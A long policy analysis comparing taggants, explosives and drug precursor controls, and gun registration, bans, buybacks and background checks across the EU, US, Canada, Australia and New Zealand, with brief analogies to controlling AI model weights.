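Identification taggants are microscopic particles with a coded pattern of layers, which a manufacturer mixes into each batch of explosives. Investigators who find them in the debris of an explosion can read the code, identify the batch and use sales records to list the buyers. ATF tried them in the late 1970s, and in 1979 they helped investigators trace the dynamite in a fatal truck bombing in Maryland to its buyer. Switzerland has required taggants since 1980.

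American explosives makers objected that the particles, known as taggants, might make some products less stable and would add to the cost of millions of lawful blasts to help solve a few crimes. The National Rifle Association opposed putting them in gunpowder. Congress cut off money for ATF's programme in 1980. It returned to the idea after the Oklahoma City bombing and ordered a new study in a 1996 law, but excluded black and smokeless powder. The National Research Council examined those powders separately and in 1998 advised against requiring taggants in either for the time being.

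Investigators can use a taggant to trace an explosive only to its last recorded buyer, who may be the victim of a theft, and they can't trace it to a buyer if nobody recorded the sale. Blasting products were the main material in only 11 of the 661 explosions from 2021 to 2025 for which ATF knows the material, so a tagging law limited to those products would have given investigators a lead in fewer than 2% of them.

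## What happened when governments controlled the ingredients of bombs and drugs?

Precursors, the ingredients of home-made bombs and illegal drugs, are harder to regulate than finished explosives because nearly everyone who buys them wants them for something harmless. They include chemicals found in fertiliser, disinfectant, shampoo, nail polish remover and cold medicine.

### A ban, a licence or a register

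The closest thing to a direct comparison of designs comes from the European Union. Regulation 98/2013, which applied from September 2014, restricted seven chemicals above a set strength. By default, private individuals could not buy, import, possess or use them. A member state could instead license private buyers or, for three of the chemicals, require only registration, in which the shop recorded the buyer's identity and completed the sale. Businesses could buy all seven without a licence. Under every design, sellers had to report suspicious purchases, thefts and losses.

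In January 2017, 12 of the 28 member states had bans and 16 had licensing, registration or both, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2017). The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) gave a finer breakdown for February 2018:

| Rule for private buyers | Member states |
|---|---|
| Ban on all seven chemicals | 12 |
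| Licensing for all seven | 8 |
| Ban on some, registration for others | 5 |
| Ban on some, licensing for others | 2 |
| A mix of all three | 1 |

When the European Commission proposed the regulation in 2010, it wanted licensing throughout the EU. In 2017 it concluded that governments still disagreed about whether to ban the chemicals or allow controlled sales, and that it was too early to measure the results in detail. But it found fewer restricted products on the market. Some manufacturers had stopped making them, and some shops had stopped selling them even where the law allowed it.

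A year later there was more evidence, but most of it was still opinion. Twelve national authorities, 70% of those that reported, told the European Commission that the chemicals had become noticeably harder for the public to get. In one country, police cases involving precursors had fallen by a third. In 2015 a German shop reported a suspicious purchase by a customer who had given a false name, and the report helped police stop a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt. However, only 24 of the 273 businesses surveyed replied. A study of large online retailers found almost no restricted products, but the evaluation concluded that such products were easy to buy online.

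Attacks with home-made explosives became more common over the same period. The Commission counted at least 195 deaths in such attacks between November 2015 and May 2017, though gunmen killed most of the victims in the deadliest one, in Paris. Some attackers had bought restricted chemicals by falsely claiming to need them for work.

It is hard to tell from this which type of regime worked best. The Commission published no attack figures by type of regime, partly to avoid exposing weak points, and each country had chosen its own regime. Buyers could also cross borders. One state reported at least six cases in which people from countries with stricter rules came there to buy precursors. Sellers found the purchases suspicious, and arrests followed.

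The costs are also of little help in choosing between the three designs, because most of them arise under all three. The Commission's best estimates were €232 million a year for businesses to report suspicious sales and €17 million to train staff, both with wide margins of error. An outside estimate put the cost of explosives attacks in the EU at €779 million in 2015 and €586 million in 2016. To cover the reporting and training costs, the rules would have had to prevent about 24% of the damage that would otherwise have occurred in 2015 and 30% in 2016, and nobody knows whether they did.

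### Why the EU gave up registration

A more obvious defect of registration was that someone who expects to die in an attack has no reason to hide from a sales register. Investigators repeatedly found, after an attack, that the attackers had signed for precursors at several shops under their real names. Police can still use a register to spot a threat, but only if somebody reads it in time, and most of the six states that used registration had no system for checking entries. One state carried out more than 250 checks on sellers and found breaches in over a quarter of them.

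Licensing lets an official look at the applicant's criminal record, ask what the chemical is for and suggest a weaker product before any sale. The European Commission also considered abolishing licensing, but thought this too radical because some private users had a real need for the chemicals. Six of the ten authorities that gave a view on their licensing regime called it efficient, although they were judging their own work.

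Very few people applied for a licence. Between the start of the regulation and the 2018 assessment, authorities across the EU received fewer than 1,000 applications and granted fewer than 500 licences. Most applicants wanted to clean swimming pools, bleach hunting trophies or fuel model aircraft and cars. Approval rates ranged from 86% in one country to 1% in another, where officials thought a weaker product would almost always be enough. Countries differed in whether they granted or refused licences by default.

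In practice, licensing was often close to a ban. The Commission took the low numbers as a sign that hobbyists had switched to safer products. There is some support for this from one country with a hunting tradition, where hunters accepted a weaker bleach after a ban. But the figures would look much the same if people had kept old stock or bought online without a licence.

### What a precursor licence covers now

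The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) ended registration and extended the restrictions to nine chemicals. It still bans private buyers by default. States may license private use of four of the chemicals, up to a maximum strength. They may not license the other five, because the EU found no legitimate private need for them at restricted strengths.

The licence combines all the forms of control that earlier laws kept apart. A private person needs it to acquire, import, possess or use the chemical. The authority must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether an alternative exists, what convictions the applicant has and how they will store it. A licence lasts no more than three years, and its holder must report a significant theft or loss within 24 hours. People who had lawfully bought a newly restricted product could keep it for only a year, until February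 2022.

The seller must check the licence and the buyer's identity at every sale, and write the amount sold on the licence. To guard against false claims of professional use, the new rules also require a business customer to give its registration number and say what the chemical is for. The seller must then judge whether that use fits the customer's trade. Anders Breivik, whose bomb killed eight people in Oslo in 2011, had set up a farming company to buy fertiliser, so this check depends on how closely the seller looks.

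Online marketplaces have lighter duties because the EU wanted to cover them without treating them as sellers. They must look for suspicious sales on their sites and report them, but they don't have to verify each buyer, and the regulation expressly does not require them to monitor everything.

The Commission has since evaluated the 2019 rules and found shortcomings. A consultation on revising them ran from March to June 2025, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation. The revision might also cover chemicals that attackers could use for purposes other than making explosives. In its internal security strategy, the EU promised a proposal in 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025).

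Britain chose licensing in 2014 and kept it after leaving the EU. In Great Britain, a private person needs a Home Office licence to import, acquire, possess or use a restricted precursor, and unlicensed possession carries up to two years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show suspicious circumstances, as they do under section 4 of the Explosive Substances Act. The Home Office reviewed the system after the 2017 bombings at Manchester Arena and Parsons Green (Northern Ireland Office, *Explosives Precursors Consultation Response*, 2025). Regulations in 2023 tightened the checks on business customers. The EU's 2019 regulation has applied in Northern Ireland since February 2021 (Northern Ireland Office, 2025).

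### Unfinished rules in the United States

The United States has no national licence for private buyers of explosives precursors. In December 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that the Oklahoma City bombers used. Buyers and sellers would have to register, and the department would check them against its list of suspected terrorists. Sellers would confirm each buyer's registration, keep records and report thefts.

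Congress gave the department a year to finish the rule. The department published a proposal in August 2011 but had still not issued a final version more than a decade later, so the transfer rule never governed a sale. The department struggled because the rule had to cover so many people, including farmers and small rural dealers, many of whom had never dealt with a security agency. It expected the rule to cost hundreds of millions of dollars over ten years.

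A separate programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, did take effect. From 2007 it required sites holding large amounts of any of about 300 chemicals to report them. The department ranked the sites by risk. High-risk sites, which numbered about 3,200 in the programme's last years, had to write a security plan, accept inspections and have staff checked against the terrorist list. These were mostly custody duties, so they didn't control who could buy a chemical in a shop.

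The programme started slowly and approved its first security plan only in 2012. It also relied on companies to report their own chemical stocks. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, blew up and killed 15 people. The owner had never reported its ammonium nitrate to the department, although it held far more than the reporting threshold.

By the early 2020s the programme was working better, and its inspectors were still finding at least one security gap in more than a third of their visits. The programme's legal authority then expired on 28 July 2023, because the Senate had not passed an extension that the House had approved almost unanimously. The agency could no longer inspect sites, check their staff or require them to report, and sites could choose whether to keep their fences and locks. Two years later Congress had still not restored the programme.

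The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had pointed out the larger gap in a 2018 report, *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals*. American controls concentrated on factories, warehouses and shipping, and did much less about shops and websites. The report compared a ban on sales to the public, a ban with exemptions for licence holders, a register of sales, and voluntary measures such as training shop staff to notice odd purchases. These options resemble the EU's, and the committee studied the EU's experience.

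The committee did not recommend any one option. A ban would do most to block access but would also burden lawful users most, while voluntary measures were cheap but easy to ignore. The committee asked the government to properly analyze specific proposals before imposing any, and to give voluntary schemes more support in the meantime. It also recommended more consistent oversight of binary explosives, such as exploding targets for shooters. Federal law generally let anyone buy the two parts without a permit, because they were not an explosive until mixed.

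### A treaty on drug ingredients

Drug precursors have had worldwide rules for much longer. Article 12 of the 1988 UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances requires its members, which include nearly every country, to prevent the diversion of listed chemicals. The Convention originally listed 12 chemicals in two tables.

Governments must supervise the companies that make and distribute the chemicals, watch for suspicious orders, and make traders label shipments and keep records for two years. For chemicals in the stricter table, an importing country can ask for notice of each shipment before it leaves, so it can check whether the buyer exists and needs that much. More than 100 governments have asked for these notices, which are now sent through an online system run by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the UN's drug treaty monitor.

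The Convention mainly regulates manufacturers and traders. It also requires countries to criminalise possession, but only when the holder knows that the chemical will be used to make illegal drugs. This offence is much narrower than holding an explosives precursor without a licence. It protects innocent warehouse owners, but prosecutors have to prove knowledge, which was the problem with the older American law on pathogens.

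Before a chemical is added to the control list, the International Narcotics Control Board assesses how much traffickers use it and how controls would affect lawful trade. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs then votes. Adding the chemical takes a two-thirds majority, and the decision binds members 180 days after they receive notice. In October 2021 the United States asked for controls on three fentanyl ingredients. The commission agreed in March 2022, and the controls took full effect late that year.

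### Two suppliers shut down in 1995

The best measurement of what precursor control can do is in *The War on Drugs: Methamphetamine, Public Health, and Crime* (2009), by the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia. The paper examines what happened after the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) closed two suppliers in May 1995. The two companies appear to have provided more than half of the precursors that American methamphetamine producers used.

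A sudden event of that size is rare in drug enforcement, which usually tightens gradually. This one let Dobkin and Nicosia look for a break in the trend at a known date. They took prices and purity from the DEA's records of undercover purchases and seizures. To measure the effects on people, they concentrated on California, where they used hospital records, drug treatment admissions, urine tests of people under arrest, and police figures on arrests and crime.

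| Measure | Largest change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its old level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
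| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

The share of arrested people who tested positive for methamphetamine also fell by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially, although many people assume that drug users steal to pay for drugs.

One event can't show what another closure would do, and nobody can observe what would have happened in California if the suppliers had stayed open. Still, several independent sets of records changed together just after the closures, and it is hard to think of another cause. If hospital admissions rose back to their previous level at a steady rate over the 18 months, the closures prevented about as many admissions as California would normally have had in four and a half months. Closing two companies had a real benefit, but it was temporary because producers found other suppliers.

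Later American rules restricted sales at pharmacies. A 2006 federal law put cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter, limited how much each person could buy and required shops to record buyers' identities. Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg examined such state and federal rules in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014). They found that the rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories that police discovered by 36%, with most of the drop among small ones. They found little sign of an effect on the drug's price, its purity or how many people used it. Large producers, many of them in Mexico, did not depend on American pharmacies. The rules may still have been worthwhile, because fewer home laboratories mean fewer fires and poisoned children.

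### New ingredients for old ones

Mexico then restricted pseudoephedrine and had largely banned it by 2008. Large producers switched to a method that doesn't need it. Within a few years, the DEA's laboratories found that nearly all the methamphetamine they sampled was made with the new method, and the drug was again cheap and very pure. The controls had reduced the use of pseudoephedrine but had no lasting effect on the price or purity of methamphetamine.

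Producers have since commissioned "designer precursors", which are chemicals closely related to a controlled one that a chemist can easily convert into it. Most have no other use. They are legal to trade until a government lists them, and by then the supplier may have switched to another. The INCB's annual reports on precursors describe this as one of the main weaknesses of the 1988 system, which lists chemicals one at a time.

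Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid many times stronger than heroin, has followed the same course. China controlled all fentanyl-type drugs in 2019, and Mexican groups increasingly made the drug from imported chemicals. The UN commission had controlled two fentanyl ingredients in 2017. It added the three that the United States requested in 2022 and another two in 2024. After each decision, some producers instead bought the chemicals needed to make the newly controlled ingredients. Those chemicals have more lawful uses and more sellers.

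Governments have begun to control whole families of chemicals at once. The 2024 decisions covered 18 substances, including some that traffickers had hardly used yet. The INCB also circulates a watch list of chemicals that countries need not control, so that companies can question unusual orders. In 2026 the EU added nine more drug precursors, most of them used to make synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants (Abi Hana, *EU controls nine drug precursors following first EUDA assessments*). Two months earlier, the European Commission had proposed replacing the EU's drug precursor laws (*Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report*, 2025).

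Family-wide lists suit designer precursors, because banning a chemical with no lawful buyers does society almost no harm. They are a poor fit for ordinary industrial chemicals, because a list that reaches far enough back along the production chain eventually covers things that paint, plastics and medicine companies buy every day.

### Where upstream control works

Controlling ingredients works best at a chokepoint, a stage that most of the supply must pass through and where officials need to watch only a few parties. The DEA found one in 1995. The EU has none for explosives precursors, because so many household products contain them. The European Commission said the main challenge for national authorities was the number of sellers, and contrasted this with the much shorter supply chain for drug precursors. One British survey found that many shopkeepers did not know they were selling explosives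 precursors, which would keep them from reporting suspicious customers.

The number of lawful buyers matters as much. Before the EU banned private buyers from purchasing four chemicals, countries that offered licences for them received almost no applications, so a complete ban was easy to justify. In the United States, too many farmers relied on ammonium nitrate for a ban to be practical, and even a register proved too difficult.

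A control on an ingredient works best when lawful users have a good substitute and offenders have only a poor one. A hunter who can bleach a trophy with a weaker product loses little under a ban. But the Commission acknowledged that bomb-makers could replace at least one of the chemicals it wanted to restrict, and methamphetamine producers replaced theirs entirely. Regulators seldom know how good offenders' substitutes are until offenders have tried them.

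The sedative methaqualone, sold in America as Quaalude, came close to that ideal. It was widely abused around 1980, and traffickers relied on powder from a few factories abroad. Other sedatives could replace it in medicine. American diplomats persuaded the governments concerned to stop the supply, the United States banned the drug in 1984, and it almost disappeared from the American market. It remained common in South Africa, where illegal laboratories learned to make it.

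## What do gun laws show about registration, bans and background checks?

People use chemicals up, so a rule on new sales soon covers most of what they have, but guns last for decades. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that American civilians owned about 393 million guns in 2017. A new possession rule has to deal with guns that people bought lawfully before it existed. A law on model weights that the public has already downloaded would face a similar problem.

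American federal law requires machine guns to be registered and has barred private buyers from acquiring new ones since 1986. For ordinary rifles and pistols, it relies on dealers to run background checks on buyers, and it forbids possession only to certain people, such as those convicted of serious crimes.

### A tax that worked like a licence

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934, after years of gangland shootings. Officials doubted that Congress had the power to ban guns, so the Act put a $200 tax on each transfer of a machine gun, silencer, or short-barrelled rifle or shotgun. The tax was about the price of a new Thompson submachine gun. The original bill also covered pistols and revolvers, but Congress took them out.

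As inflation reduced the real value of the tax, the paperwork came to matter more than the money. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Haynes v. United States* (1968) describes the procedure in the 1960s. A buyer had to submit an application with fingerprints, a photograph and a certificate from the local police chief, and the Treasury had to approve it before the gun changed hands. "Transfer" included lending the gun or giving it away. Anyone who wanted to make such a weapon had to declare the plan beforehand and go through similar checks.

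The Act also required anyone who possessed one of these weapons to register it, unless they had made or acquired it in compliance with the other rules. So the duty to register fell almost entirely on people who had already broken the law. When federal prosecutors in Texas charged Haynes with possessing an unregistered firearm, he argued that the duty to register violated the Fifth Amendment by forcing him to incriminate himself.

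The government replied that his offence was accepting a gun that no earlier owner had registered, so his own failure to register was irrelevant. The Court instead found that the possession offence and the failure to register were the same offence, and that anyone who registered had good reason to expect prosecution. It ruled that a proper claim of the privilege was a complete defence to either charge, but left Congress free to tax and regulate guns. Chief Justice Warren dissented.

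Congress rewrote the Act later that year. Now only people who lawfully make or import a weapon register it, and a buyer gets the registration through the approved transfer. Someone who already has an unregistered gun can't register it, but having it is still a crime. The new Act also barred prosecutors from using registration papers as evidence of the filer's earlier offences. Congress gave people who already owned unregistered guns a 30-day amnesty in November 1968. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rewritten Act in *United States v. Freed* (1971). An American law that ordered people to register illegally obtained weights would need similar protections.

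### Dealers, barred buyers and a frozen stock

The Gun Control Act, also from 1968, required dealers in ordinary guns to hold a federal licence. It also ended most mail-order sales; Lee Harvey Oswald had bought the rifle that killed President Kennedy by mail order. The Act barred several groups from buying guns, including people with serious convictions, fugitives and users of illegal drugs. But buyers only had to sign a form saying they belonged to none of these groups, and the dealer usually had no way to check.

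The Brady Act of 1993 added the background check. At first local police had up to five working days to look into a handgun buyer. Since 1998 dealers have contacted an FBI system that usually answers within minutes. If the FBI hasn't decided after three working days, the dealer may generally complete the sale. The man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015 had bought his pistol that way.

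The check applies to licensed dealers, and someone who occasionally sells a gun doesn't need a licence. Federal law lets a private owner sell to a stranger from the same state without a check, unless the seller has reason to think the buyer is barred. Some states require checks on these sales too. In a national survey published in 2017, Matthew Miller and colleagues found that 22% of owners who had acquired a gun in the previous two years had done so without a background check.

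A 1986 statute made the two systems even more different. It banned private possession of any machine gun not lawfully registered before 19 May of that year, but let owners keep and sell the older ones (grandfathering). It also forbade the federal government to set up a register of ordinary guns. When police recover a pistol, ATF therefore has to trace it from the manufacturer to the dealer to the first buyer, and often can't trace it any further.

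### Why registered machine guns seldom turn up in crime

In 2016, ATF counted about 176,000 machine guns that private owners could still buy and sell. Since nobody can add to the supply, many cost tens of thousands of dollars. Accounts usually cite two killings with lawfully registered machine guns since 1934, one by an Ohio police officer. There is no official count, so there may have been others.

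In 1984, ATF's director, Stephen Higgins, told Congress that violent crime with registered machine guns was too rare to be a law enforcement problem, so the 1986 ban can't be the main reason for the low rate. Registration, fingerprints and the wait for approval were already in place. These requirements deter people who want a gun for a crime, because the government knows who has it. But they also select for patient people with clean records, who would probably have committed few crimes even with unregistered machine guns.

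Most criminals also had little need for a machine gun, because a pistol is cheaper and easier to hide, and Congress had left pistols out of the 1934 Act. Prohibition had ended a few months before the Act passed, which removed much of the gangs' reason for shooting at each other. The record shows that registered owners rarely misuse their machine guns, but for these reasons it doesn't show how many lives the Act has saved.

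Criminals have lately found a substitute, a conversion device small enough to hold between two fingers that makes a common pistol fire automatically. ATF reported that police recovered 5,454 of these devices between 2017 and 2021, up from 814 in the previous five years. Some owners make them on a 3D printer. Federal law treats the device itself as a machine gun, so nearly every private owner commits a serious crime just by having one.

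### When the law reached guns people already had

Machine guns were rare when Congress began to register them. Several governments have since tried to register or ban guns that many people owned, with very different results.

| Measure | Guns registered, declared or surrendered | Estimated number covered | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996 ban | About 640,000 surrendered | No reliable count of banned guns | Unknown |
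| Canada, long-gun registration (2003 deadline) | About 6.4 million registered | About 8 million | 80% |
| New York, 2013 registration rule | 44,485 registered | About 1 million | 4% |
| New Zealand, 2019 ban | 61,332 surrendered or modified | Unknown; one critic's figure implies 184,000–245,000 | 25–33% on that figure |
| Canada, ban since 2020 (individual owners) | Over 68,000 declared | 136,000 to about 500,000 | 13–50% |
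| New South Wales, buyback from November 2026 | 1,949 surrendered, 8,946 more offered | About 1.1 million registered guns, most of them still lawful | About 1% |

The figures in the last column are much less reliable than those in the second. Police can count the guns people bring in, but the number still at home is an estimate, often by someone with a stake in the answer.

Canada's Firearms Act of 1995 required owners to hold a licence and register every gun, including ordinary rifles and shotguns, which earlier law had not required them to register. When the grace period ended in June 2003, about 1.6 million of these long guns, one in five, were still unregistered. These figures come from a Globe and Mail story summarised in *1.6 million shun gun registry* (2003), published by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association.

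Statistics Canada lacked the data to estimate reliably how many guns there were in Canada, according to parliamentary records on openparliament.ca, and its 1976 survey had found just over 5 million guns of all kinds. In a 2011 debate, also on openparliament.ca, the minister responsible pointed out that the previous government could raise the compliance rate by lowering its estimate of the number of long guns.

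The cost made the register notorious. The government had first expected to spend CA$2 million after fees, according to NRA-ILA (2002), citing the Toronto Star. By March 2005 the net cost was CA$946 million, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006). That figure covers the whole programme, including licensing, so it overstates the cost of registration alone. Part of the overspending came from a computer system that contractors began building before Parliament had settled the rules. The agency in charge also didn't know how many of its records were incomplete. When it revoked someone's registration certificate, it had no formal way to learn whether the police had followed up.

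Canada's new government argued in 2006 that the gun register did little against crime. Of 549 murders in 2003, only two involved long guns known to be registered, out of nearly 7 million registered long guns, according to Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada. The pattern is the same as with American machine guns, where people drew the opposite conclusion. Supporters of a register can take it as a sign of success, and opponents as a sign that the register covers the wrong people. Neither conclusion follows without knowing what the owners would have done if there had been no register. The figure also leaves out murders in which police never established where the gun came from.

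The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-19* ended long-gun registration in April 2012 and required the destruction of the existing records. Gun owners still needed a licence, and handguns and some rifles still had to be registered. Quebec later set up its own long-gun register.

The missing records became a problem eight years later. In May 2020, after a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia, Canada banned more than 1,500 makes and models of what it called assault-style firearms. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025) estimated that the ban covered about 150,000 guns. Officials knew the owner and address for about 110,000 of these, because those models had always required registration. The other 40,000 were a guess, based on 2012 records plus 25% for market growth. The gun industry used import permits to estimate a total of 518,000. *Cost Estimate of the Firearm Buy-Back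 Program* (Giswold and Stanton, 2021), written for Parliament's budget office, compared the two figures but could not fully reconcile them. Nearly all the difference was in the number of unregistered guns.

Individual owners had from January to March 2026 to declare their guns for compensation, and 37,869 owners declared more than 67,000 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). Late entries brought the total above 68,000. PolySeSouvient, a campaign group that wants stricter laws, noted in *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026) that this was half the 136,000 guns the government had planned to buy. On the other side, Wilson's *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (2026) urged gun owners to withdraw their declarations and complained that the official target kept changing.

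The figures for businesses are a reason to treat all these estimates with caution. Officials had estimated that businesses held about 9,000 of the guns banned in 2020, but a first round of compensation, limited to those guns, collected more than 12,000. A second round, which also covered guns banned in 2024 and 2025, brought claims for another 61,900, according to the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026).

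Local politics seem to have affected compliance too. The Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026) lists 7,334 guns declared in Alberta and 15,600 in British Columbia, although Alberta had slightly more of the formerly registered guns. Alberta and Saskatchewan passed laws against the programme, and PolySeSouvient counts about 8,600 declared guns in those two provinces that nobody has collected. By November the federal government had not published how many guns it had recovered anywhere in the country.

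Owners who declared nothing can still lawfully keep their banned guns, more than six years after the 2020 ban. In April 2026 the government warned that they would face criminal liability after 30 October, but in June it extended the amnesty until 90 days after the Supreme Court of Canada rules on the ban. The government expects that ruling in 2027. The SKS, a rifle that PolySeSouvient says killers have used more than any other in recent mass shootings, remains legal to buy.

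### Buybacks in Australia and New Zealand

Australia acted much faster. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, its governments agreed within two weeks to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, register all guns and require every owner to show a genuine reason for having one. A small addition to income tax paid for a compulsory buyback. Owners handed in roughly 640,000 guns. This is often described as a fifth of all guns in the country, but that assumes there were more than 3 million, and some estimates were lower. The number of banned guns that stayed hidden is even less certain.

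Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before 1996 and kept falling afterwards, and researchers still disagree about how much the law contributed to the decline. Peter Reuter and Jenny Mouzos called their 2003 assessment *A Massive Buyback of Low-Risk Guns* because killers had seldom used the kinds of gun that the government bought.

The same objection came up after December 2025, when two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The federal government announced a national buyback, but only two of the eight states and territories joined, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory. In the first month, owners in New South Wales handed in 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) had reported that owners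 might return hundreds of thousands. Owners get up to A$1,000 per gun, but a second phase in 2027 will pay up to A$10,000 for expensive models, which gives owners of those models a reason to wait.

Perez (2026) reported in *None of them* that the state's police minister, Yasmin Catley, believed none of the surrendered guns would have been used in crime. She is probably close to right about guns that licensed owners hand in for cash. But one of the Bondi gunmen was a licensed owner with six registered guns, so a clean record and registration don't rule out an attack.

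In New Zealand, a licensed gun owner killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019. Parliament banned most semi-automatic guns the following month and gave owners until December to hand them in. Compensation came to about NZ$120 million, under the NZ$150 million budget, but administration costs nearly doubled to NZ$35 million, according to Giswold and Stanton. New Zealand had no general gun register, and its Auditor-General concluded that nobody could work out what share of the banned guns had been handed in. *Trudeau government ‘buy back’ firearms plan may cost up to $6.7 billion*, from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that opposes such bans, put the share at between a quarter and a third, which is more precise than the evidence allows. New Zealand opened a register in 2023.

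New York's result was the weakest. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, the state banned sales of assault weapons in 2013 and let people keep those they had if they registered them by April 2014. The state released the figures only after a lawsuit. They show that 23,847 people registered 44,485 guns. The usual estimate of about a million eligible guns comes from the gun trade, and some owners had lawfully altered their guns so the rule no longer applied. Even if only a quarter of that number were eligible, fewer than one in five eligible guns were registered. New York offered no payment, and several county sheriffs said publicly that they would not enforce the rule.

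Money, local support and existing records probably all affect compliance, but these cases differ in too many ways to show how much each one matters. Of the three, existing records are the most clearly useful to the authorities. Canada's records show officials where to look for most of the guns on one of its lists, but officials can't count the guns on the other.

### What the research finds on checks, permits and bans

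RAND, an American research institute, has spent a decade sorting studies of gun laws by quality. It published the fifth edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, in January 2026. The edition covers 18 policies and is the last, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *RAND ends 2 gun violence research initiatives* (2026).

RAND's ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not the size of an effect. Broadly, RAND calls evidence "limited" when at least one sound study finds a significant effect and no equally good study contradicts it. "Moderate" evidence requires two or more such studies. The top rating requires at least three that find effects in the same direction, using at least two separate datasets.

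| Policy | Finding | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks by dealers | Fewer firearm homicides | Moderate (2026) |
| Background checks on private sales | Fewer homicides | Moderate (2026) |
| Permit needed to buy a gun | Fewer homicides, with and without guns counted together | Limited (2026) |
| Permit needed to buy a gun | Fewer suicides | Limited (2020) |
| Ban on high-capacity magazines | Fewer mass shootings | Limited (2023) |

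We Are The Mighty, a military news site, reported the 2026 ratings, and the older ones come from RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) and *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023). Earlier editions found the evidence on how assault weapon bans affect mass shootings inconclusive. Mass shootings are rare enough that studies could easily miss a real effect.

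Some of the best evidence supports a custody duty. RAND found strong evidence that child-access prevention laws, which punish adults who leave guns where children can get them, reduce injuries and deaths. Moderate evidence also supports a possession rule aimed at a small group. Rosanna Smart, lead author of the 2023 edition, told Governing that taking guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders can reduce killings of partners.

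A low rating often means that there are few good studies of a law, partly because American governments funded little gun research for decades. Andrew Morral, who led RAND's project, argued in a RAND newsletter that lawmakers can't wait for strong evidence on everything and will sometimes have to rely on weaker studies and logic.

### Connecticut's permit law

A permit law moves the background check from the shop to the police. Since October 1995, anyone buying a handgun in Connecticut, even from a neighbour, has needed a permit. To get one, they must apply to the police in person, pass a background check and take at least eight hours of safety training. Kara Rudolph and colleagues (2015) estimated the law's effect in *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides*.

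Murder was falling across the country, so comparing Connecticut before and after 1995 would reveal little about the law's effect. The researchers built a "synthetic" Connecticut by mixing data from states without such a law. They chose each state's share, with the shares adding up to one, so that the mixture matched Connecticut as closely as possible in the years before the law. The estimated effect in year *t* is *Y*(Connecticut, *t*) − Σ *s*ⱼ*Y*(*j*, *t*), where *Y* is the firearm homicide rate and *s*ⱼ is the share of state *j*.

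Over the law's first ten years, Connecticut's firearm homicide rate was 40% lower than the mixture's. Homicides without guns showed no such gap, as one would expect if the law had made guns harder to get and nothing else had changed.

The main criticism is that Rhode Island made up most of the mixture. It is a small state with few murders, so a few unusually violent years there in the early 2000s could make Connecticut's law look more effective than it was. When Alexander McCourt and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, extended the data to 2017 in a 2020 paper, the estimated reduction shrank to 28%. They also found that firearm homicides in Missouri rose by 47%, relative to its own synthetic comparison, after the state repealed its permit law in 2007. Results from two states that changed their laws in opposite directions are stronger evidence than a result from one, but RAND's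 rating of "limited" still seems fair. The Connecticut study also cannot separate the effect of the permit from that of the training or of checks on private sales.

### Guns that nobody sells

Dealers' background checks apply only when someone sells a gun. Under federal law a "firearm" includes the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism and normally carries the serial number. People can buy most other parts by post without a check. Anyone who can legally have a gun can also make one for their own use without a licence or a serial number.

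Some companies built a business on this by selling kits in which the frame was almost finished, often with the drill bits needed to complete it. They said they were not selling firearms. The buyer could finish the gun at home in minutes with common tools (Langholz, 2025, *Garland v. VanDerStok*). No dealer had checked the buyer, and police who later recovered the gun had no serial number to trace. Police reported about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" from crimes in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021 (Roll Call, 2025, *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’*). Better reporting by police probably explains some of the rise.

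In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treated many kits and unfinished frames as firearms. Their sellers would have to get licences, mark serial numbers, keep sales records and run background checks, like other gun dealers. Makers, sellers and hobbyists sued, arguing that Congress had regulated guns, not collections of parts.

The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025 by seven votes to two, with Justices Thomas and Alito dissenting. The statute covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and it names starter guns, which need some work before they can shoot a bullet. Justice Gorsuch reasoned for the majority that Congress must therefore have meant to include some unfinished weapons. One kit, sold as "Buy Build Shoot", took a first-time builder about 21 minutes to assemble.

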